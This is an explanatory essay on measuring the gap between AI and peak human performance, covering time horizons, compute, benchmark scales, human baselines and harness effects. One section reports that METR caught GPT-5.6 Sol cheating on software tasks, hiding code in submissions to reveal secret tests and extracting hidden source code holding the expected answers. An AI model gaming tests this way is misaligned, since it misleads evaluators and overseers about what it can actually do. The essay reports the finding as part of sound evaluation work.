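# How far AI is from the best human performance: estimating how many steps of improvement remain

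## What is being estimated and the arithmetic behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outdo most people at some kinds of work and fail at other work that any competent employee can do. Forecasters, AI companies and governments want to know how far these systems are from the best human performance, because plans for jobs, security and regulation depend on it. Measuring the gap and counting the steps of improvement needed to close it is more careful than answering with a date, as many of them do. The gap is the distance between the best current AI result and a stated level of human performance on a stated scale. A step is a fixed unit of improvement, such as a doubling of the length of task that a system can finish. Counting steps still involves guesswork, but it lets two people who disagree about a date find out whether they disagree about how many steps remain or how fast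 AI will make them.

### One working week

This section estimates how many steps of improvement today's AI systems need before they can complete research tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour working week. They would need to succeed four times out of five.

The scale used here comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks. They defined the time horizon of a model (a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) as the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% success, the rate this case needs. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,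 estimates the current level using figures from inside two AI companies. He finds that on real work, models reach 80% success at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools.

The arithmetic has two lines:

steps remaining = (human level − current AI level) ÷ size of one step

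time remaining = steps remaining × time per step

Each step of improvement is a doubling, so the formula subtracts the base-2 logarithms of the two levels. With levels measured in minutes, each logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach that level from one minute. Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, or 11.2 doublings, and sixteen minutes is 4.0 doublings, so the gap is 7.2 steps. *METR Time Horizons* gives seven months per doubling as METR's older estimate, and at that rate the gap would take about 51 months to close.

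### What can serve as a step

Steps of improvement can be measured in training compute as well as in doublings of the time horizon. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Forecasters usually count it in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

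Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so a raw count of operations understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much training computation would have had to grow to bring the same gain without the better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. A developer that also quadrupled its raw computation in that year would raise its effective compute 14-fold, or 1.15 orders of magnitude.

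Test scores give a third unit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Percentage points on a single benchmark are a poor unit because the best systems soon score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. This problem, called saturation, often arises within two years of a benchmark's release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, by its own account. To avoid it, the research organisation Epoch AI fits results from several dozen benchmarks into one ability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

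People also count progress in model generations, where a generation is the jump from one named release to the next. Companies choose the names, so a generation has no fixed size. GPT-6 Astra, by name a generation after GPT-5.6 Sol, scored four points higher on the ECI. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so this generation amounted to less than one doubling. Other forecasters list the abilities that AI systems lack and count how many remain. That count is even harder to convert into time, because one missing ability may take a month to develop and another ten years.

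The units can be roughly converted into one another. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds the relationship given in its title. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, so the 7.2 doublings of the working-week case come to about 3.1 OOM of training compute, or 36 ECI points by Naam's rule. These conversions are loose, partly because the compute rule uses 50% horizons while Naam's uses 80% horizons. The compute rule also compares models from different dates, so it attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

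### Where the errors enter

The size of a step is a choice. The other three numbers in the formula depend on both choices and measurements, and each can be very inaccurate.

The human level depends most on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The target varies just as much when it is measured in computation. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) uses a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, with 2020 algorithms, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. It also tries 10^31 as an alternative. The choice between these two requirements alone changes the estimated distance by five tenfold steps.

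The estimate of the current AI level depends on the tasks and on the success rate. Naam finds that ECI scores would predict a horizon on METR's benchmark 33 times longer than the sixteen minutes at OpenAI. That is nearly nine hours, which would put the working week only 2.2 doublings away. The success rate matters almost as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. So the horizon at OpenAI for a 50% success rate is somewhere around two hours, about three doublings above the sixteen minutes Naam gives for 80%. The horizons also changed when METR (2026) used the same method to re-estimate 14 models on a new set of tasks, though generally within the earlier margins of error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the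 full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Forecasters estimate the time per step from past progress and apply it to the future. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

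Newer evidence, however, suggests that progress has sped up. METR staff examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At rates within that interval, a gap that took 24 months to close at the old rate would take 9 to 16 months. Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

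A reader of such a report may have to revise both parts of the formula at once, the distance left and the rate of progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that less progress was needed to fully automate AI research than he had thought, and that the field was moving towards it faster than he had thought.

For the working week, two current levels and two speeds give these times:

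| Current level at 80% success | 3.6 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (real tasks at OpenAI, as adjusted by Naam) | 26 months | 51 months |
| About 9 hours (predicted from ECI scores) | 8 months | 15 months |

If the estimate of the current level or the human level is off by a factor of two, the estimated time remaining changes by the time one doubling takes, but the same error in the time per step doubles or halves the whole estimate. When many steps remain, the time per step therefore deserves more of a forecaster's attention than the exact current or human level.

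### Why "what percentage of the way are we?" misleads

An older method uses experts' estimates of progress instead of scales and steps. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, began asking people who had worked in a branch of AI for twenty years what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. The answers he collected in *AI Progress Estimate* cluster around 5 to 10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at under 1%. There were a few exceptions, including constraint satisfaction, where Boi Faltings said programs had passed human level twenty years earlier.

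AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates the time remaining by dividing the years worked by the fraction of the distance covered, then subtracting the years worked. Five per cent in twenty years gives 20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 = 380 more years. The median for Hanson's respondents was 372 years, counted from 2020. When machine learning researchers were asked nearly the same question in a 2016 survey, the median was 36 years. Experience explains part of the difference, since the answers of the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their field implied 142 years, and the answers of those with under ten years implied 24.

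We would expect that pattern if progress had been speeding up, since veterans average over more of the slow years. AI Impacts offers this explanation, as well as the possibility that newcomers overrate recent work. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents did say that progress in their field was accelerating.

The main reply to Hanson is that his rule's prediction depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose someone puts $1,000 into an account that grows by 7% a year and wants $1 million. The balance reaches $100,000, a tenth of the target, after 68 years. Hanson's rule would then predict 612 more years, but it takes only 34. Wealth that grows at a constant percentage rate should be measured by its logarithm. On that scale, $100,000 is two thirds of the way from $1,000 to $1 million, which matches the share of time elapsed (68 of 102 years).

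The inputs to AI research did grow like this. The computing power available to researchers rose roughly a thousandfold over Hanson's twenty years. Another 372 years "at current rates" would therefore include growth by a further factor of 10^56, and it is hard to believe that human-level ability needs that much.

The two readings can give very different estimates. Suppose something doubles every year and has reached 1% of its target after twenty years. Hanson's rule gives it another 1,980 years. But going from 1% to 100% takes only log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, so at the same rate it would get there in under seven years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil often illustrates this with the Human Genome Project, which by his account in Fortune had finished 1% of its work after seven years of a planned fifteen.

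The genome is an easy case, though, because it has a known length and everyone could count how much of it the project had read. "Five per cent of the way to human-level analogical reasoning" has no such unit, and nobody can say whether Mitchell had a straight line or a curve in mind. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* raises the possibility that respondents expect steady exponential growth but don't call it acceleration. So the logarithm reply defeats the 372-year estimate but doesn't provide another date, which would require a measured quantity. The method also has a poor record. Cardie's 20%, given in 2013, implied eighty more years for language processing, but within about ten years it was hard to name a standard task in that field on which models still did worse than people.

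### Bounds and central estimates

An upper bound on the gap is a number of steps that the true gap should not exceed. A forecaster gets one by choosing the assumptions that make the gap larger, such as a demanding target and the lowest credible estimate of current systems' ability. Choosing the opposite assumptions gives a lower bound. In the working-week case, the 7.2 doublings from real tasks lean towards an upper bound, because some failures on those tasks come from bad instructions or bad tools that Naam's correction may have missed. The 2.2 doublings from benchmark scores lean towards a lower bound, because benchmarks contain mostly tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and ordinary research includes many tasks that a program can't mark this way.

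The upper bound is useful for testing the view that week-long tasks will stay out of reach for decades. Even 7.2 doublings at the slower speed take 51 months, so anyone who holds that view has to explain why the doublings will stop. The lower bound is useful to people who must have something ready beforehand, such as a safeguard or a law, and need to know how little time they might get. In the table, that is eight months. This figure combines the fewest steps with the fastest speed; using an average speed instead would not give a lower bound on the time.

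A central estimate suits decisions that need a single number, such as a budget or a bet, and is the easiest of the three to score afterwards, but it should come with a range. Sarma and colleagues go further and advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". That advice is sound for contingency planning but less helpful to someone who has to sign a ten-year contract. People often mistake a bound for a forecast.

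### A test, a job, the best person alive

"Human level" can mean different things. A system matches people on a test when it equals the human baseline, the score that people got on the same tasks under stated conditions. It matches them at a job when it does all of the work to an employer's standard, including the parts nobody wrote down. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

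The gap can also vary widely within a single job. At OpenAI, agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks in writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. Judgment seems to lag furthest. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

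Peak human performance is the level of the best person alive, or of the best few, and an estimate depends on whom we choose to count. Most human baselines come from people well below that level. Naam notes that METR's task times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist in the relevant field may work up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so the working week that looked 2.2 doublings away on benchmark scores could be 5.5 away when measured in a specialist's hours. This corrects only for speed. The best mathematicians also prove theorems that an average mathematician would not prove in any number of weeks, and a scale of working hours can't measure that difference.

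## Fixing both ends of the gap: which people and which AI result

Whether an AI system is above human level on a test depends on which people took the test. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, has three human scores. People with a PhD in another subject, or working towards one, got 22% right. One group of specialists in the subject got 81%, and another, recruited by OpenAI, got 70%. A model that scores 75% is five points above one group of specialists and six points below the other.

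Part of the gap between specialists' and non-specialists' scores comes from the design of the test. Its makers kept questions that most non-specialists got wrong, so non-specialists scored below the 25% that guessing among the four options would give.

### The levels in use

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gathers these scores and about twenty others from published research. It sorts them into four levels of individual ability and a separate category for committees, groups whose answers are counted together.

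| Level | Whom the Lab includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 34.5% on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 22% on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond |
| Top performer | Elite performers, the top 5% of test-takers, or the best result | 90% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions |
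| Committee | A majority vote or team score within one of the levels | 35% on FrontierMath, a set of research-grade problems |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which level of human performance AI is compared with. On the Lab's ability scale, the top performer is as far above the domain expert as the domain expert is above the average human.

The levels are based on little evidence, though. Most have two to four scores each, and some of those scores come from one person. The 90% on MATH came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the skilled generalist's 40% on the same problems from one computer science student. The Lab's expert score on MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate by the test's authors.

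Group scores need particular care because there are several ways to combine people's answers. The 35% on FrontierMath counts every problem solved by at least one team, so possibly no single team came near 35%. The teams were drawn from 40 outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, and had four and a half hours and internet access. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, individual crowd workers averaged 77% while a human panel reached 98%, so a model that scores 90% is ahead of the typical worker but behind the panel. If a group gets credit for anything that one of its members solved, it should be compared with a model that gets several attempts and keeps its best.

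On RE-Bench, the gap between AI and people depends heavily on which human level is used for comparison. RE-Bench is a set of AI research engineering tasks, such as making a training script run faster, scored so that the supplied starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, give a median human score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The 90th percentile is about 1.22, and they put the best person at about 1.5. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That was five times the two-hour median and about 0.06 below the eight-hour median, but it was 0.9 below the best person, a gap about fifteen times as large.

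The 1.5 used as the best human score on RE-Bench is a judgment rather than a measurement. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged estimates of the highest score possible on each task, which gave 1.67, and chose a lower figure to make sure that it was achievable. Around 5% of human attempts reach 1.5 or more, but they still treat it as the level of the single best person, because some of those attempts owed their score to luck or to an easy task, and nobody is lucky every time. The estimate is reasonable, but any forecast that starts from RE-Bench depends on it.

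### From rank to standard deviations

A person's rank in a field can be turned into a distance from the typical member, if we assume that ability follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread. About two thirds of people are within one SD of the middle. The conversion is:

SDs above the median = Φ⁻¹(1 − rank ÷ number of people in the field)

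Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative function, converts the share of people below someone into that person's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a field of 2 million people as an example. In a field that size, the person at rank 1,000 is above 99.95% of the others, and Φ⁻¹(0.9995) is about 3.3.

| Rank in a field of 2 million | SDs above the median |
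|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 (top 5%) | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4.9 |

If the people who take a test are typical of their field, the label "top performer" for the top 5% covers everyone from 1.6 to 4.9 SD above the mean.

The table also shows why a small sample misses the peak. The best of ten people drawn at random from this field averages 1.5 SD above the median, which is around rank 120,000. The best of a hundred averages about 2.5 SD, or rank 12,000. A sample needs nearly 1,400 people to have an even chance of including anyone from the top thousand. If a benchmark tests ten professionals and reports the highest score as the human ceiling, that ceiling could be more than 3 SD too low.

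Real samples are not random. Researchers look for good people, which helps, but the very best have little reason to give up a day for a contractor's fee. Luck, however, raises the highest score in a group, so that score usually overstates the ability of the person who got it, as with the top attempts on RE-Bench.

Many samples are much too small for any of this to matter. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI models playing visual games, lists the human references for the tests it uses. One comes from 106 people recruited through the platform Prolific, and another from 16 adults with degrees. A third comes from two computer science graduate students, and the paper uses the score of just one of them, a novice, as its human reference for first-time play.

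The conversion assumes that ability follows a normal curve as far out as one person in two million, which nobody has checked. The result also depends on how many people the forecaster counts as members of the profession, since the best of 20,000 people is at 3.9 SD, a full SD below the best of 2 million. Redwood Research also warns that its estimates mix SDs within a profession with SDs in the general population, such as those for school examinations.

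SDs also make the top people in a field look close together. The distance from rank 1,000 to rank 1 is 1.6 SD, the same as from the median to the top 5%. In research, where the best people seem to achieve far more than the typical researcher, an SD near the top probably represents a larger difference in output than an SD near the middle. Redwood prefers SDs overall but thinks the logarithm of rank, which counts each tenfold improvement in rank as one step, may describe AI progress better around the level of the top humans. Beyond that level, it expects the rank scale to make progress look slower than it is.

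### Time, pay, tools and familiarity

A human baseline depends on the test conditions, most obviously the time limit, as well as on the people. On RE-Bench, the median score rose more than fivefold when people had four times as many hours, so "the median professional" can mean two very different levels of performance unless the time limit is given.

Pay matters in less obvious ways. Kwa and colleagues paid METR's baseliners, the people whose working times underlie its time horizons, for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. They then calculated the baseliners' own 50% time horizon by the method they use for models and got only about 1.5 hours. Someone willing to work for eight hours should have a horizon of about eight hours. Taken literally, the 1.5-hour figure would mean that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had overtaken skilled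 professionals in 2025.

The authors think 1.5 hours is artificially low, mainly because of the bonus scheme. A baseliner who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to a task that suited them better. Others lacked the expertise for a task or stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The bonus scheme could have caused a large error, since the difference between 1.5 and eight hours is 2.4 doublings.

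To keep such failures out of the scale, Kwa and colleagues timed only the successful attempts, which creates a bias in the other direction. People who succeed at a hard task tend to be quick, so the task's rating is too short, and models that complete it get too little credit. This matters most for current models on long tasks, where the effect is greatest because often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded.

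The times for short tasks have a different problem. The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Tools can raise human scores as well as AI scores. RE-Bench's human baseliners could use AI tools, so their scores may partly reflect the AI available at the time. The rules for METR's other long tasks restricted such tools, and the researchers discarded attempts that broke those rules.

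The largest distortion in METR's data comes from familiarity with the material. Its baseliners are hired professionals who know their trade but have never seen the code they are working on. Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from one of METR's code repositories and compared baseliners with the staff who maintained the repository. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a baseliner 81, and both produced work that was ready to use. On another, a maintainer needed 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's version still needed changes.

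A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. The more optimistic estimate for the working-week case put AI 2.2 doublings away, measured in baseliners' hours. If the target is instead a week of work by someone who knows the code, we add the two figures, and the same model could be 4.5 to 6.4 doublings away.

The true correction is probably smaller, since a newcomer has to learn a codebase only once. That learning takes up most of the time on a five-minute repair but much less of a month-long project. The two problems above fit this pattern, with ratios of about 16 and 6, but two cases can't establish it, and the whole experiment had only five. For a week-long task, one or two extra doublings seem more sensible than four. Kwa and colleagues also found that the models' success rates on these problems matched predictions based on the baseliners' times but fell below those based on the maintainers'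 times. Time horizons therefore measure AI against capable outsiders, although an employer is usually comparing it with insiders.

Wei and colleagues examined human baselines across AI evaluations in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they found existing baselines neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. The paper recommends a checklist, which the Lab considers a useful standard for recording the details of human tests.

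*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, a developer that cites a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It should also report any differences between the people's test and the model's, and justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure it used for the model. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU has no participants to describe, so it would not count as a human baseline under these rules.

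### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The AI result also depends on test conditions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% under different conditions on the same set of tasks from ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses small puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal themselves.

The two results came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and gives it tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before acting. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

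| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing only the effort setting moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly moves it with the other harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

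An earlier experiment helps explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

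Still, there is a good argument for a minimal harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes a trial of a harness that a Duke University team had built around a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the gain came from the team's thinking about particular games, and it didn't carry over to others.

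This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter. Memory and summarising are general features, and any developer can use them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Provider Adapter result is therefore better for comparing AI with people, though the Standard result is better for comparing companies' models because only the model changes.

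Mixing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. The Next Web admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the second score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain. The same article reports that scores in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. Astra's rate of hallucination, or made-up answers, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. An estimate should therefore give the date of the score it uses.

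### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's score of 62.7% measures its efficiency relative to people, not the share of games it won. For each level a model completes, the scorers divide the human baseline number of actions by the number the model took, and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels in a game count for more. A small bonus for beating the baseline can make up for a weaker level, but no game can score above 100%.

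The baseline for a level is the upper median result among the people who completed it the first time they played the game. With four or five finishers, that is the third-best result. About ten members of the public tried each game, in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. The organisers paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 per game solved, and did not select them for skill. The baseline excludes anyone who failed to finish the level, so on hard levels it reflects a typical result among the minority who succeeded.

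That minority can be very small. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that failed this condition, so the 100% was a requirement for including games and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

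OpenAI estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is consistent with the many unfinished games in those records. Astra's lower result, 62.7%, came from a separate and harder set, so even that result is probably above the average tester's. It is 37 points below the official reference.

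ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. This closes the gap to the median successful player from the general public. It does not measure the gap to peak human performance, since ten people from the public are very unlikely to include an outstanding puzzle-solver.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

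Even with the same harness, the result can depend on a decision by the testers. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

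METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. If the target is a 40-hour working week at 50% success, the model is 1.8 doublings short by the first figure, 0.8 doublings past the target by the second, and more than 2.7 past it by the third. The lowest and highest figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 16 to 32 months of progress at the two speeds in the working-week table.

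An employer would agree with METR's usual rule, since copying the expected answer doesn't help on a job where nobody has written one. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. The 270-hour estimate partly measures how good the model is at beating the scoring program. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model at this level. The resulting estimate of 71 hours has a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

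METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. A forecaster who needs a cautious figure can use the 11.3 hours, with its interval of 5 to 40 hours, as an upper bound on the gap. The 270 hours can't be used as a lower bound, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons anywhere near that long.

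### What an estimate must state

For the human end:

- the level, the number of people tested, how the testers found them and, for a peak, the size of the field
- the time limit, the pay, the tools allowed and how well the people knew the material
- whether the figure is a mean, a median, a best score or a group result, and what happened to failed attempts

For the AI end:

- the exact model, the date of the result and who ran the test
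- the harness, the tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the cost
- how the testers treated cheating
- the margin of error, and the range within which the test can measure at all

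## Choosing a scale on which steps are equal

The distance between an AI result and a human level can vary greatly with the scale used. Suppose an older model solved 50% of the tasks on a test, the current model solves 90%, and the best people solve 99%. The table shows how much of the gap between the older model and the best people the current model has closed on each scale.

| Scale | Older model | Current model | Best people | Share of the distance covered |
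|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of tasks solved | 50 | 90 | 99 | 82% |
| Log-odds of success | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 48% |
| Tasks attempted per failure | 2 | 10 | 100 | 8% |

All three rows describe the same results and rank them in the same order. To count steps, though, a forecaster needs an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature. Finishing places in a race form only an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the distances between them.

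### Percentages and log-odds

A percentage score is the share of attempted tasks that were solved. Each point means one more task solved in every hundred, whichever task it is.

Points on a benchmark are equal steps only if its designers spaced the tasks evenly by difficulty, which they rarely have a way to do. Vaintrob's *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* uses FrontierMath as an example. The test has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 points means 60 more solved. The score would rise by the same amount whether the model had become much better at mathematics or had picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need.

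Percentages also have a floor and a ceiling, and the ceiling causes saturation. On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing. Mistakes in the answer key can lower the ceiling to below 100%.

Log-odds remove the ceiling:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. An increase of one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, so the log-odds are 0. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.2, and at 99% the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore a gain of 2.4, slightly larger than the gain of 2.2 from 50% to 90%, because it cuts the failure rate tenfold instead of fivefold.

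Gains in percentage scores can therefore shrink even when progress is steady. If a series of models starts at 50% and gains 0.8 log-odds a year, its scores are 50%, 69%, 83%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The yearly gains fall from 19 percentage points to 2, so progress would seem to be running out on a chart of the percentages, although the models improved at the same rate throughout.

Near 0% or 100%, a single question can change log-odds a lot, and at exactly 100% they are infinite. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct adds 0.7 log-odds, as much as going from 50 to 67, so one faulty question can count for as much as seventeen good ones. Log-odds are also specific to each test. The same improvement in a model might add one unit on one benchmark and three on another, and the formula gives no way to tell which is right.

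### Elo ratings

Chess players have used a version of log-odds for decades. The Elo system gives each player a rating R, and the ratings predict results:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A draw counts as half a win. An Elo difference is the log-odds of winning multiplied by about 174, so raising the chance of winning from 50% to 90% takes 382 points, and raising it from 90% to 99% takes 417.

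AI leaderboards get their ratings by showing people two models' answers and asking which is better. An equal step in Elo is an equal change in the odds of winning such a vote, and for a game that may be all we want to know. But the rating gap between two contestants also depends on how well the contest detects differences between them. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines a worker, Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose her, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Although neither worker has changed, Alice's rating is far above Bob's with the first employer and about level with his with the second.

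Players can also become too strong for a contest to show which of them is better. The best chess engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournaments start their games from unbalanced positions to tell them apart.

### Prediction loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(pᵢ) over N tokens

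Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The unit is the nat. A fall of 0.1 nats, say from 2.0 to 1.9, means the model assigns the right token a probability about 10% higher on average. That makes a 100-token passage about 22,000 times more probable.

Loss is precise, and developers can forecast it well from training compute. But it can be compared only between models that read the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. A one-nat drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in anything people want from a model. Lewis compares loss to reaction time, which correlates weakly with intelligence in people, although nobody thinks someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as clever. A more basic problem is that loss can't measure the gap to the best people, because a great surgeon's or mathematician's work has no score in nats.

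### Ability scores and how the ECI joins its benchmarks

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods used in many school and intelligence tests, estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Elo formula with questions as the opponents. Each extra unit of ability raises the log-odds by one on every question, easy or hard, and in that sense the steps are equal.

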